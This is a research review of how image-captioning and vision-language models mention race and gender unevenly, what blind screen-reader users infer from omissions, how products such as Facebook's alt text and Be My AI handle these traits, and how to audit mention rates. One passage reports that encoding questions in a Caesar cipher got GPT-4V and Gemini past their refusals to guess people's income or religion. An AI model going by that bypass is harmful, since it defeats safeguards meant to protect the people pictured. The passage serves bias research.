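Recall disparity is better evidence that something besides the captions' level of detail is involved. FuseCap and ShareGPT4V mention almost the same share of objects, yet the disparity is 9.9 for FuseCap and 24.9 for ShareGPT4V. ShareGPT4V's captions mention handbags more often in pictures of men than in pictures of women, while COCO's show almost no difference. This resembles the human habit of remarking on the unexpected, but few men in COCO's pictures are likely to have handbags, so a small number of captions could have produced the difference.

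The study did not test race. However, GPT-4 Vision mentions race unevenly when it describes people, and ShareGPT4V supplies 1.2 million of its captions. Another VLM trained on those captions could also mention race unevenly, even if its developers never used a caption written by a person.

Newer machine-written captions do not always name race or gender. Girrbach and colleagues had InternVL3, an open VLM, describe the people in LAION-400M. Of the four captions they print as examples, two describe a "woman" and two a "person". None names anyone's race, though one mentions "traditional Middle Eastern attire". They checked the captions for bias and found few crime-related words and a generally positive tone. This check would not detect unequal mention of race or gender, because "a Black woman smiling" and "a woman smiling" are equally positive.

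### Race words in descriptions

*When AI Describes Race?* tested captioning models on photographs of people from Brazil and on the faces in UTKFace and FairFace, and examined which racial groups the captions mentioned. The models often treated white as the default and named other races explicitly, at rates that varied by group.

Because mention rates vary between groups, a single comparison of white and non-white people would miss part of the pattern. The human annotators in the portrait study varied too, naming race much more often for Asian people than for Black women. A model could have a large mention gap for one group and hardly any for another.

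The Brazilian photographs form a new dataset, TSE, which records both how people identify themselves and how others classify them. Most of the studies of annotators and older models had only one kind of label. With both, researchers can check whether a model's race words follow a person's appearance or identity, and how the mention gap changes with the choice of label. This matters most for people who see themselves differently from how others classify them.

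Photographs from Brazil also test the white default in a different way. Among human annotators, the default may depend on where the writer lives, but a model applies the patterns in its training text to pictures from anywhere. The Brazilian study found that existing models capture Brazilian racial categories poorly. One likely reason is that Brazil's census uses the category *parda*, for brown or mixed-race people, which has no everyday English equivalent. A model might omit race for such a person or choose a label from the United States. In a count of race words, the omission would look the same as leaving out a white person's race, and the U.S. label would count as a mention even if it were wrong.

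Rates measured on face collections may not apply to ordinary photographs. A close-up of a face leaves little to describe except the person's appearance, so a model may mention race more often than it would in a photo of someone cooking or playing basketball.

In *VISBIAS*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) used Google Images to collect pictures of people at work, ten for each combination of seven occupations (including nurse, firefighter, lawyer and basketball player), two genders and five racial groups. Six systems each described all 700 pictures 16 times, producing 11,200 descriptions per system.

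To compare the descriptions, they used the Marked Words method of Cheng and colleagues, which finds words that are significantly more frequent for one group than for a reference group. The reference groups were White people for race and men for gender. The table shows the words for race, ethnicity or skin in the resulting lists for Asian and Black people.

| System | Average length in tokens | Words for Asian people | Words for Black people |
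|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 140 | asian | african, american |
| GPT-4o | 109 | none | none |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61 | asian | africanamerican, american, black |
| LLaMA 3.2 Vision | 61 | asian | skin, dark |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 64 | none | none |
| Midjourney | 35 | asian, chinese, japanese, vietnamese, thai | black, african, american, afrocaribbean |

Huang and colleagues report that words such as "Black" and "Asian" are prominent in descriptions of those groups, while "white" appears far less often in descriptions of white people. The result is more striking because they kept only pictures whose descriptions on Google Images stated the person's race, so the white people in the set had already been described as white on the web.

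The method identifies unequal wording but does not show how often a model uses each word. A word can be listed because it appears in 5% of descriptions of one group and almost none of the other, or because it appears in 80% of one and 10% of the other. The lists are also short, with about ten words for each group and system, so GPT-4o and LLaVA may have used race words that are not listed.

Many of the listed words have nothing to do with race and presumably describe objects in the pictures, such as "laptop", "desk" and "statue" for Asian people and "peppers" and "burger" for Black people. Each racial group has only 140 pictures, and a model that describes the same plate of peppers 16 times will use the word 16 times. Treating those descriptions as independent makes accidental differences between pictures look more reliable than they are. This is less of a problem for "Asian", because the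 pictures in that group were chosen to show Asian people.

Length may help explain why these systems use race words when the older captioners did not. A COCO caption has about 11 tokens, while GPT-4V's descriptions average 140. A longer description leaves more room for an optional adjective, much as the ten labels in the portrait study gave human workers more chances to name race. But Midjourney's descriptions are short and full of race words, so length cannot be the only influence. Huang and colleagues also had the models sample their words, whereas many older systems picked the most probable caption.

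The available evidence on instruction tuning comes from their other tests. GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer multiple-choice questions about a pictured person's income, education, politics or religion. Yet GPT-4V and Gemini used race words when simply asked to describe the picture. Training a model to refuse direct questions about people therefore doesn't make it describe different groups evenly.

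The refusals also depended on the form of the request. Huang and colleagues encoded the questions with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4V and Gemini then answered the multiple-choice questions, while GPT-4o still refused. All the models answered yes-or-no questions comparing two people, even without the cipher.

GPT-4o's stricter safety training may not be why its list contains no race words. LLaVA's list contains none either, but LLaVA answered the multiple-choice questions and assigned religions according to ethnicity. A model can evidently leave race out of descriptions without being generally reluctant to judge people. A proper test would compare the same model's descriptions before and after instruction tuning, since GPT-4o and LLaVA differ in too many other ways.

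Leaving out race can be a fault when a person's identity is part of what the picture is about. *Automatic Image Descriptions*, a small Brazilian accessibility study, tested how ChatGPT and Gemini described seven images that contained markers of identity. The descriptions were coherent, but some omitted those markers, used generic language or included stereotypes. Seven images are too few to estimate how often these problems arise, but they show that omission and stereotyping can occur in the same products.

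Developers have since replaced the commercial models that Huang and colleagues tested. Published mention rates by race are hard to find for models released in 2026. There is more recent evidence for image generators, which turn words into pictures. Balestrio tested the versions of Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 available in January 2026. Each model generated 400 images for each of four phrases, such as "a person, photorealistic", and more than 96% of the people in the images appeared white.

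A generator would learn this default if its training captions rarely said "white", because "person" would then accompany mostly white faces. It would also learn it if most of the people in its training images were white, whatever the captions said. The result confirms that white remains the default in recent products, but it does not show whether this comes from uneven captions or uneven images. The products had no shared default for gender, since Gemini produced more women and GPT Image more men from identical phrases.

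### Gender words in descriptions

Huang and colleagues' lists contain gender words for both women and men. "She", "her" and "woman" are more frequent in descriptions of women, and "he", "his" and "man" in descriptions of men. This differs from the result for race but matches the human captions, which usually mention gender whether the person is a woman or a man.

Huang and colleagues report that the systems mainly associated "doctor" with men and "nurse" with women, although the researchers had collected equal numbers of pictures of women and men in each occupation. The pictures may still have differed in ways that affected the choice of word, for instance if more of the male doctors wore white coats. Similarly, workers in the ManyNames study called male athletes by their sport more often than they did female athletes.

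*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) measured gender errors in six open VLMs. The table gives the error rate for men minus the error rate for women, in percentage points, when the models had no examples to follow. A negative number means the model was wrong more often about women. DCI is another set of photographs with human captions. The pronoun tests use VisoGender's pictures of people at work. The model has to continue a phrase such as "the doctor and" with "his" or "her", followed by either the worker's equipment or another person.

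| Model | Captions, COCO | Captions, DCI | Pronouns, equipment | Pronouns, other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | −0.94 | 0.84 | −2.90 | −8.89 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −0.09 | 0.84 | −27.54 | −45.36 |
| Idefics3 | −1.69 | −1.68 | −1.45 | −8.10 |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | −0.09 | 0.00 | 13.04 | 35.91 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.00 | −0.84 | −4.35 | −3.36 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.19 | −0.84 | 2.90 | 3.64 |

The caption gaps are tiny compared with the gap of about −30 points for the early captioner Show and Tell. The two studies used different selections of COCO images, but that could hardly explain such a large change.

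Xiang and colleagues point out that three of the models reverse direction between COCO and DCI, and warn against judging a model from one dataset. The warning is sensible, but the reversals are weak evidence for it, because the DCI test has only 119 images of each gender and a gap of 0.84 points amounts to one image. The pronoun results are better evidence. MiniCPM has almost no gap in its captions and a very large one in its pronouns, and Phi-3.5 has a large gap in the other direction. The pronoun test offers only "his" and "her", so a model can't avoid gendered words as it can in a caption.

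The main experiment concerns in-context learning, in which a user puts a few worked examples in the prompt and the model follows their pattern without further training. Xiang and colleagues gave the models up to eight captioned example images showing only men, only women, equal numbers of each, or a random selection.

Examples of one gender mainly increased errors about the other and left errors about the same gender nearly unchanged. With eight examples of men, five of the six models, all but Qwen3-VL, shifted towards more mistakes about women on COCO. With examples of women, four of the six shifted towards more mistakes about men on COCO, and all six did on DCI. The shifts were smaller in captions than in pronouns, where eight examples of women moved MiniCPM's gap from −27.5 to 27.2.

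The effect did not appear when the models answered questions about images, a task that seldom requires a gendered word. Standard scores for caption quality also stayed stable while the gender errors shifted, so someone who adds examples to a prompt to set the style of captions could change how the model describes women and men without seeing it in those scores. Choosing examples that resemble the new image did not solve the problem. The COCO pool from which Xiang and colleagues drew their examples had 538 men and 267 women, and the chosen examples reproduced that imbalance.

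Their error rate counts a caption with no gendered word as correct. A model that began to write "person" for women it had previously called men would make fewer errors but might also create a mention gap. They therefore also define a "reveal rate", their term for the mention rate for gender, and the error gaps are best read together with it.

These tests use people whose gender the annotators considered clear. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) instead tested four VLMs on pictures of workers whose gender was ambiguous. The models classified every firefighter as male. They also classified hairdressers as male 88–97% of the time, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. They classified babysitters, 93% of whom are women, as male 72–97% of the time. No mostly male occupation produced mostly female answers.

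Job stereotypes cannot explain these answers, since they would have made the hairdressers and babysitters female. For florists, one model's reasoning included the point that people typically associate the job with women, but its final answer was still male. Show and Tell's captions of kitchen scenes were similarly skewed towards men.

The answers show which gender the models choose when they classify an ambiguous person. A caption could avoid that choice by saying "hairdresser". When a model does add a gender, its choices are more one-sided than the guesses of COCO's workers, who sometimes wrote "woman" for an unclear figure when the setting suggested a woman.

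## What blind users hear and what silence tells them

A blind person who hears "a man cooking" from a screen reader (software that reads on-screen text aloud) can't check the picture for the man's race. The missing word may still be a clue to his race, but how good a clue depends on how often the person or program that wrote the description leaves race out for each racial group.

### Working out race from a missing word

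In a hypothetical set of 100 photographs of one person each, 80 of the people are white and 20 are Black. A system names race for 5% of the white people and 60% of the Black people. It therefore calls four people white and 12 Black, and gives no race for the other 84, of whom 76 are white and eight are Black. Before hearing a description, a listener who knew these proportions would put the chance that a person is white at 80%. After hearing one without a race word, the listener should raise it to 76/84, or about 90%.

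The same calculation can be written with odds, where m is the mention rate and 1 − m is the share of people whose race the system omits:

odds of white after silence = odds of white before × (1 − m(white)) / (1 − m(Black))

The odds that a pictured person is white rather than Black start at 4 to 1. The system omits race 2.375 times as often for white people as for Black people (0.95 / 0.40), so when a caption doesn't mention race, the odds rise to 9.5 to 1.

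A listener would wrongly infer that the eight Black people whose race the system omits are probably white. The listener would become more confident in this mistake as the system named race for more of the other Black people. If the system named race for 95% of Black people, only one of the 20 would have their race omitted, but a listener would be almost 99% sure that this person was white.

COCO's captions mention race for 0.03% of white people and 0.54% of Black people. At those rates, hearing no mention of race would raise a listener's estimate that the person is white from 80% to only 80.1%. The ratio between the two rates is higher than in the hypothetical set, but listeners can infer little from silence because COCO's workers almost always omitted race for both groups. A listener who pictures almost everybody in such captions as white already had that default and didn't learn it from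 the pattern of omissions.

Real listeners also don't know the mention rates, because they can't see the people whose race the captions leave out. In the hypothetical set, the listener hears "Black" 12 times and "white" four times. Someone who took those words for a fair sample would conclude that three quarters of the people were Black. Someone who already believed that most of them were white would conclude that the system seldom mentions white people's race, and would start to assume that people are white when their race isn't mentioned. A well-informed listener should therefore arrive at the 90% figure, but actual listeners may conclude something else.

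Listeners can also learn something when a description leaves out gender, because descriptions usually name it. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 people look conventionally male or female, and that a system calls 2% of them, and half of the other 50, "person" instead of "man" or "woman". It would then use "person" 44 times, 25 of them for people whose looks don't fit the conventions. Hearing "person" would raise the chance that someone belongs to that small group from 5% to 57%, although the word is meant to avoid making a claim about gender.

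### Being taken for white

Haben Girma, a Deafblind human rights lawyer, is Black. *The case for describing race in alternative text attributes* (Adegbite, 2022) quotes a tweet in which she wrote that she is so used to blind people telling her they thought she was white that it no longer surprises her. She asked people who write image descriptions not to skip race. She also mentions her own race when she speaks in public. At a White House event, she began by telling the audience that she was a Black woman in her 30s in a blue dress, with a guide dog on the floor in front of her (Girma, 2024, *Slow-shaming is Ableist*).

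Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 screen reader users for *It's Complicated*. Other blind people regularly take one of the participants, an Indian woman, for white. Some had told her they imagined her as blonde, or that she talks like a white girl. Another participant had taken a name from their own culture, hoping that blind people and callers would stop assuming they were white.

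These accounts are good evidence that some blind people assume by default that others are white, but they don't show that image descriptions caused the assumption. The Indian woman's acquaintances were judging by her voice, and Girma doesn't say in the tweet what gave people the wrong idea.

Blind people take an interest in race too. For *Do Blind People See Race?* (2010), the researcher and lawyer Osagie Obasogie interviewed people who had been totally blind since birth. According to Eveleth's *Blind People Can Still Identify Race (And Be Racist)* (2013), he concluded that they understand race as well as anyone else and that they understand it visually. Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2013) retells some of the interviews. One man described a blind white friend who started dating the woman who worked as his reader, then broke up with her when somebody told him she was Black. A blind Black man said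 that blind people who meet him find a reason to touch his hair. People who aren't told someone's race may try to find out, or they may act for months on a wrong assumption.

Neither Bennett and colleagues nor the later interview study of an AI description tool tested what listeners conclude when a description leaves out race. Hanley, Barocas and colleagues wrote in *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) that the inferences blind people draw from partial descriptions warranted further study. They were thinking of details such as a beard or jewellery, but leaving out race raises the same question. A direct test would give two groups of blind listeners the same descriptions of people whose race isn't mentioned, mixed with other descriptions that differ between the groups. One group's other descriptions would mention race equally often for people of all races, while the second group's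 would mention it more often for some races than for others. Both groups would be asked what the people whose race wasn't mentioned look like. If their answers matched, unequal mention would not be contributing to the default assumption that people are white, at least over the length of the experiment.

### What listeners want to know, and in which words

Bennett and colleagues chose people who had personal reasons to care about wrong descriptions. Seventeen were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour, 11 were non-binary or transgender, and three were in both groups. The researchers recruited them largely through activist groups, and acknowledge that the participants were probably more comfortable discussing identity and knew more about bias in AI than a random sample would.

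The participants wanted to know other people's appearance far more often than they described their own. Twenty-two posted photographs at least once a month, and 21 of those wrote descriptions for them. Twenty regularly described what they were doing and wearing, and 17 described equipment such as white canes. Only three mentioned their race, gender and disabilities from time to time, as a reminder. Most of the others thought it unnecessary because their friends already knew what they looked like.

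Silence in a friend's post can therefore mean that the writer expects the reader to know already. That reason doesn't apply when the readers are strangers. Of the 19 people who did not describe their own appearance to friends, 11 said they would consider it in a public post, and 16 would if they were speaking about their race, gender or disability. Six of the 25 already described themselves, online or aloud at events. They saw this partly as a way to counter the assumption that people are white, cisgender and nondisabled unless someone says otherwise.

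When a conversation concerned identity, nineteen participants especially wanted to know what the other people looked like. One Black DeafBlind man had disagreed online with an activist, who told him that he was talking to her as men typically talk to women. He hadn't known that she was a woman. Another participant would probably have challenged someone for using in-group language if a sighted friend hadn't explained that the writer was a person of colour and could use it. Some avoided such discussions altogether because they feared making mistakes that a glance at a profile picture would have prevented.

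About half wanted the information to judge who appears in films, advertisements and other media, and about half wanted it to find people like themselves or decide how openly to speak. The Indian woman learned that a colleague was Black only when the colleague complained about earning less than a man. She would have liked to have such conversations earlier. Ten wanted the information when looking for a particular perspective, such as a business with a Black owner. One woman with wavy, frizzy hair doesn't trust a hair product if she can't tell whether the model in the advertisement has hair like hers.

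In *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*, Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020) interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people and found that their preferences for image descriptions also depended on where the image appeared, such as on a news, shopping or dating website. According to Bennett and colleagues' summary of the study, some participants wanted race mentioned only in pictures about social justice, some wanted it every time, and some doubted that anyone could judge it correctly from a photograph.

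Participants in the 2021 interviews agreed more about wording than about when to mention appearance. They wanted writers who know the person in the image, or can ask, to use that person's own terms. Otherwise, 24 of the 25 preferred that writers describe visible details instead of using labels, giving skin tone and hairstyle in place of a race, and clothing and hairstyle in place of a gender.

Bennett and colleagues use a photograph of someone walking down a street with a cane to illustrate this. For a general audience, the description can begin "A Black, disabled, non-binary person", because those are the person's own words. A writer who didn't know how the person describes themselves could write "a person with darker skin". For friends, the person's name, Leila, might be enough.

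Describing visible details instead of naming race or gender also has problems. One participant asked what "medium skin tone" could mean to someone who has never perceived colour. Others worried that sorting people into light and dark encourages prejudice against darker skin, and that a short phrase can't convey how much skin tones vary. A few non-binary and transgender people wanted descriptions to state their gender correctly, which a list of clothes doesn't do. Two participants argued that a sighted writer who has formed an opinion about someone's race or gender withholds it from blind readers by giving only neutral details.

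Fifteen participants brought up AI's biases before the interviewer did. Six wanted companies to release AI descriptions of race, gender and disability despite the risk of errors. One of them said something was better than nothing, even if the AI got some people's identities wrong. Nine wanted companies to wait until they had dealt with the risks, and ten doubted that this was an appropriate use of AI at all. Most participants had seldom or never heard the kind of description they were judging, since AI descriptions at the time rarely mentioned race.

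### Users of Be My AI

Blind people can now get such descriptions on their phones. Be My AI is part of Be My Eyes, an app that also connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video. A user takes a photograph, an OpenAI model describes it, and the user can ask follow-up questions. In *Beyond Visual Perception*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 people who regularly used Be My AI, ten of them blind and four with low vision. They also collected 50 of its descriptions, 28 of them from public posts between September 2023 and March 2024.

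Participants valued the tool's descriptions of people's hair, age, gender and sometimes ethnicity. One woman was pleased to hear "East Asian" in a description of a friend's picture, because a blind person doesn't always know such things and she wanted access to that information.

Eight of the 14 told Xie and colleagues about problems with how the tool described identity, including three with gender and two with age. The tool got one person's gender wrong after mistaking a hidden ponytail for short hair. It also called a woman with short hair "a person", which Xie and colleagues count as an inaccuracy, although the description was true and only less specific. But if the tool routinely says "woman" for women with long hair, a regular user could learn to hear "person" as a hint that someone looks unconventional, as in the example of the 1,000 people.

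The age errors were mild. The tool overestimated the age of one participant's daughter by a year, and it called someone "an old woman" because of her grey hair. The participant who reported the second error would have preferred "a woman with grey hair". Bennett and colleagues found the same preference for visible details.

The interviews can't show how often the tool makes such mistakes or whether it mentions race evenly across groups. Users notice an error only when they know the person or ask somebody sighted, so they miss most wrong descriptions of strangers. They are even less likely to notice an omission. The woman who enjoyed hearing "East Asian" would have no way of knowing how often the tool left out race when describing white people.

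Unlike alt text, the fixed description attached to an image, a tool that answers questions lets users ask about details it left out. Eleven participants had used the follow-up feature, for instance to ask about someone's expression or clothes. But a person who has already pictured a white man may see no reason to ask about his race, and the company may have trained the model not to answer.

### Facebook's automatic alt text

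Since 2016, Facebook has used computer vision to write alt text for photographs whose owners haven't written any. Hanley and colleagues read Facebook's research paper on the tool, its blog posts and the press coverage to find out what the company allowed the alt text to include. They did not test the tool.

Facebook's researchers had 30 people pick out three to ten prominent things in each photograph, from a pool of 200,000. They kept the 200 most frequent concepts, then removed 103 that were hard for an algorithm to learn, had a disputed meaning or concerned personal identity. They removed "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" because they considered gender more personal and complex than what a photograph shows, but they kept "beard" and "jewellery".

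Facebook treated race differently. The alt text normally included a concept only if the model was about 80% confident that it was present, and Facebook required confidence as high as 98% for a few sensitive concepts. A company representative told reporters that race needed a much higher level of confidence than usual, which implies that the tool could name it. In January 2021 Facebook expanded the list to 1,200 concepts without announcing any change to these rules.

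The results disappointed many users. The accessibility advocate Chancey Fleet called the tool "famously useless in the blind community". The artist Lior Zalmanson ran famous photographs through it. It described a picture of President Kennedy in his car moments before his assassination as "Ten people, car".

Hanley and colleagues argue that Facebook faced three separate problems, and that solving one does not solve the others. A model may not recognise an attribute reliably. The attribute may not be visible in a photograph, since race and gender also involve ancestry, history and how people see themselves. A correct, visible detail may also be irrelevant. A wheelchair avoids the first two problems, because a model can learn to recognise it and everyone agrees on what it is. But mentioning it in every picture of someone who uses one could draw attention to a disability that has nothing to do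 with the picture. A confidence threshold addresses only the first problem, so 98% confidence that someone is Asian does not establish that the person identifies as Asian or that the description should mention it.

Museums accept more of these risks. The two museums that Hanley and colleagues studied tell their writers to describe skin tone when it is clearly visible, and allow words for gender and race under certain conditions. Museum writers can look up who is in a picture and think about what it means. Facebook could hardly do this for the 350 million photographs people uploaded each day.

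Describing only visible features, as 24 of Bennett and colleagues' participants preferred, would let blind people draw their own conclusions. Hanley and colleagues see merit in this, partly because a listener's private guess does less harm than a label the company publishes. But the company would still choose which features to mention. A sighted person forms an impression from dozens of small details, while a listener might get only "person" and "red nail polish" and read too much into the polish. Mentioning skin tone is not neutral either, since people notice it and have words for it largely because societies have used it to sort people into races.

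Facebook could also use face recognition to name the person and leave out their appearance. It introduced this for people who opt in, and it works well when the listener knows the person. A stranger's name conveys little about how they look, and people who don't want a computer to guess their race or gender may not want it to recognise their face either.

### What other products allow

Companies differ on which personal traits their software should describe, and several have changed their approach. In 2017, Microsoft released Seeing AI, a free app that describes a blind person's surroundings. In its announcement, *Seeing AI app is now available in the iOS App Store*, the company advertised that the app would describe people's gender and facial expression. The app was still guessing age and gender when Bennett and colleagues held their interviews. One participant, who is neither a man nor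 a woman, had heard it describe them as a 35-year-old woman on one occasion and a 50-year-old man on another. Several participants used these guesses as a party game, while others found them hurtful.

In 2020 Google changed its image-labelling service to return "person" instead of "man" or "woman". Amazon's equivalent was still sorting faces into male and female in April 2021, according to Hanley and colleagues. In 2022 Microsoft withdrew the tools that let other companies' software estimate gender, age and similar attributes from a face, a decision it explained in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*.

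OpenAI's restrictions affected blind users because Be My AI depends on its models. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* (2023) reported that OpenAI had begun blurring faces for the app's testers, who had previously received descriptions of the people in their pictures. On AppleVis (2023), a forum for blind users of Apple products, one tester said that blocking the pictures was discrimination, and another replied that the tool had never described faces fully. In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), Be My Eyes sided with the testers who wanted descriptions, asking for basic descriptions of people and stressing that it was not asking OpenAI to identify anyone.

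OpenAI's *GPTV System Card*, published in 2023, leaves open whether models should infer gender, race or emotions from pictures of people at all, and whether OpenAI should make special allowances for people with visual impairments. The company had trained the model to refuse most requests about sensitive traits. It has since replaced that model several times, so the card can't establish how its current models behave.

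In the August 2026 version of *Using Be My AI*, Be My Eyes tells users that the tool can describe pictures with faces in them but can't identify people or give detailed information about them. The page has no specific rule on race or gender, so users can't tell whether either counts as detailed information. In Illinois, the tool doesn't describe faces at all. Be My Eyes believes its descriptions comply with the state's biometric data law, but it is being cautious because that law has cost other companies hundreds of millions of dollars.

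### Even and uneven rules

A company may forbid race words to avoid mistakes, but the effect on listeners depends on whether the rule works equally for everyone. The table shows the results of several rules for the 100 hypothetical photographs. The last two columns give the chance that a person is white if the system doesn't name their race, and the number of Black people, out of 20, whose race it leaves out.

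| Rule | White people named | Black people named | Chance that an unnamed person is white | Black people unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5% | 60% | 90.5% | 8 |
| Remove every race word | 0% | 0% | 80.0% | 20 |
| Remove nine in ten race words for both groups | 0.5% | 6% | 80.9% | about 19 |
| Remove only the word "white" | 0% | 60% | 90.9% | 8 |
| Name race for 60% of both groups | 60% | 60% | 80.0% | 8 |

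Removing every race word closes the mention gap, so listeners can no longer infer anything about a person's race from silence. But a listener who pictures a person as white whenever race isn't mentioned would now be wrong about 20 people, compared with eight when there was no rule. A complete ban keeps the descriptions from strengthening the assumption that people are white, but it also removes anything that would correct it. Naming race equally often for both groups avoids the misleading silence, and listeners would misjudge fewer people than under a ban, provided the labels are right.

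The third rule keeps the ratio between the two mention rates at 12, but listeners can infer almost nothing from silence, as with COCO's captions. The fourth rule widens the gap. A company is unlikely to ban only the word "white", but an instruction to mention race "when relevant" would have the same effect if writers or models never considered it relevant for white people.

Applying the same confidence threshold to everyone can also affect racial groups unevenly. OpenAI's image-matching model CLIP matched white faces to the right race word far less reliably than other faces. If a product used a model with that weakness and required 98% confidence, it would name race mainly for people who aren't white. Facebook said in 2021 that it had trained its newer model to perform consistently across skin tones, which would reduce the problem if that consistency extended to the model's confidence about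 race.

Some rules apply to questions but not to descriptions. GPT-4V, for example, refused direct questions about people's religion but still used race words unevenly in its descriptions. Be My Eyes blocks faces altogether in Illinois, which at least affects everyone. A ban on race words can still leave indirect markers of race such as hair colour, which Facebook has said it would like to add to its alt text.

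### Reasons to leave race and gender out

Zhao and colleagues, who counted the race words in COCO, ask whether captions should mention race at all. One reason to leave it out is that neither a person nor a model can be sure of someone's race from a photograph, and a blind listener can't easily catch a mistake. Facebook's researchers worried that a wrong label could lead a blind person to make an embarrassing comment to a friend. One of Bennett and colleagues' participants described a problem that remains even after someone corrects the mistake, which is that listeners have to unlearn the first image the description gave them.

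Wrong assumptions about gender seem to do more harm than wrong assumptions about race. Nine of the 11 non-binary and transgender participants said that other people's wrong assumptions had affected them badly, compared with four of the 17 people of colour. One participant expected to have to correct the AI every time they uploaded a photograph. This is a reason to be more careful with gender words, although English makes them harder to avoid.

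Leaving race out doesn't prevent mistakes, however. Girma and the Indian woman whom people imagined as blonde were both misidentified without any label. The risk of a wrong label therefore has to be weighed against the risk that the listener will guess wrong. Which mistake is more common depends on the model's accuracy and on what listeners assume when race isn't mentioned. The missing experiment would measure those assumptions. A wrong label may still be worse than a wrong guess, because a company's software can repeat the same mistake to every listener.

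Privacy is the second reason. Be My Eyes' distinction between identifying people and describing them partly addresses this concern, since a description doesn't have to reveal anyone's name. But a correct description could still expose a transgender person who has told only some people. Some of Bennett and colleagues' participants wanted to control who could hear which version of their description. Another participant feared that people from minorities would face pressure to disclose more about themselves than they wished, to solve a problem that prejudice had created.

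Twenty-four of the 25 participants wanted people to be able to decide how AI describes them and to opt out of the analysis. But if mainly transgender people opted out of gender labels, a missing label could suggest that someone is transgender. An opt-out protects people best when many others use it too, or when descriptions use "person" for everyone by default.

The third reason is relevance. The Indian woman who was often taken for white still did not want race in every description. She pointed out that sighted people may notice something else first in a photograph, whereas a written description sets the order for the reader. Someone else worried that frequent mentions would encourage some blind people's prejudices, though she didn't think this justified withholding the information. Another participant replied to such arguments that blind people should get clues comparable to those sighted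 people get, and that leaving them out suggests blind people don't need them or don't make such judgements.

Adegbite, a product designer, uses three photographs from the era of segregation in the United States to defend naming race. "Man drinking from a water fountain" accurately describes one of them, but it omits that the man is Black and that a sign reserves the fountain for Black people, which is what the photograph is about. The other two show Elizabeth Eckford and Ruby Bridges, Black students who were among the first to attend schools that had admitted only white children.

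These examples show that a rule against ever mentioning race would be wrong. They are weaker evidence for mentioning race in a picture of a man cooking dinner, where race is not the subject. For such ordinary pictures, Adegbite relies on the argument that readers will assume a person is white if the writer doesn't mention race. Adegbite's proposed alt text is also even-handed, calling Eckford and Bridges Black and calling the crowd around Eckford and the marshals escorting Bridges white.

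Readers who are used to captions that don't mention white people's race may object when one does. In *Transcript of "Look at This Photograph"*, a podcast speaker recalls describing a man in a photograph as white, after which a reader asked why his race had to be mentioned. A writer who gives in to that objection but still names the race of Black people follows the rule that removes only the word "white".

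## How to measure unequal mention

An audit of unequal mention counts how often descriptions name race for people whose perceived race the auditor already knows. The same steps work for gender:

1. Choose images that show people from each group in similar situations.
2. Get a group label for each person from observers who haven't seen the captions.
3. Generate descriptions of all the images with the same prompt and settings.
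4. Find the descriptions that name the attribute.
5. Calculate each group's mention rate, with an interval for how much it could vary by chance.
6. Check separately whether the words used were correct.

The wording of the prompt can greatly change the rates of mention. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) used six open-ended prompts. One is a request to describe the image in as much detail as possible. Another includes a statement that the researcher is studying how Americans perceive different groups, which practically invites the model to use race words. An audit of ordinary descriptions should use requests like those users make, with no hint that race is of interest.

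Some replies contain no description. In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for keywords about people in pictures. It refused 4–6% of the time when the person was obese, about five times as often as for other groups. If refusal rates also differed by race, counting refusals as descriptions without a race word would distort the gap in how often race is mentioned, so an auditor should report them separately.

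A caption can also leave the person out. Wang and colleagues checked for this in the captioning system VinVL, using COCO images in which people fill more than a tenth of the picture. VinVL omitted darker-skinned people 1.1 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people, but the margin of error was 1.6 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Accuracy should be measured separately from mention rate, because it can differ between groups even when their mention rates are equal. Suppose a system mentions race for 60% of the people in each of two groups, and is right in 95% of those cases for one group and 70% for the other. The mention gap is zero, but listeners learn the correct race of 57% of the people in the first group and 42% in the second.

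### Group labels

COCO came without labels for race or gender, so Zhao and colleagues paid crowd workers to add them to the 2014 validation images. They kept only people whose surrounding rectangle covered at least 5,500 pixels, which left 28,315 people in 15,762 of the 40,504 images. Three workers labelled each person as male or female and rated their skin colour on the Fitzpatrick scale from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). Workers could answer "unsure" to either question. The majority answer became the label.

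To catch careless work, the researchers prepared 57 test images whose labels five people had already agreed on. Each batch of 50 questions contained five of these images, and workers could submit a batch only if they labelled all five correctly.

The researchers then combined types 1 to 3 as "lighter" and types 4 to 6 as "darker". This classified 61.0% of the people as lighter and 8.1% as darker, and the rest had no clear label. Because captions describe whole images, the researchers generally gave each image the label of the person who appeared largest in it. They put images with two prominent people of different genders in a separate category.

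The labels are much better suited to an audit than anything in the captions, but they have limits. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised his scale to classify how skin reacts to sunlight, and skin colour is only a stand-in for race. Two workers who judged the same person's skin also differed by almost one type on average, which can be enough to move someone between "lighter" and "darker".

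Most of the workers were white (77.1%) and male (63.2%), which might have skewed the labels. Zhao and colleagues tested this by comparing the labels from pairs of workers. The labels differed by an average of 0.86 skin types between workers of different races and 0.87 between workers of the same race, and the results for gender were similarly close. They conclude that other workers would probably have produced similar labels. The test would not detect a mistake that workers of every background share, such as misjudging skin colour in poor light.

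Labelling errors distort the measured mention rate more in the smaller group. Suppose a sample has 880 lighter-skinned and 120 darker-skinned people, and workers mislabel 3% of the lighter-skinned people as darker. About 26 people are then wrongly added to the 120, and they make up 18% of the group labelled darker. If captions name race for 10% of darker-skinned people and 1% of lighter-skinned people, the measured rate for the darker group is 8.4% instead of 10%. Errors of this kind make a mention gap look smaller than it is.

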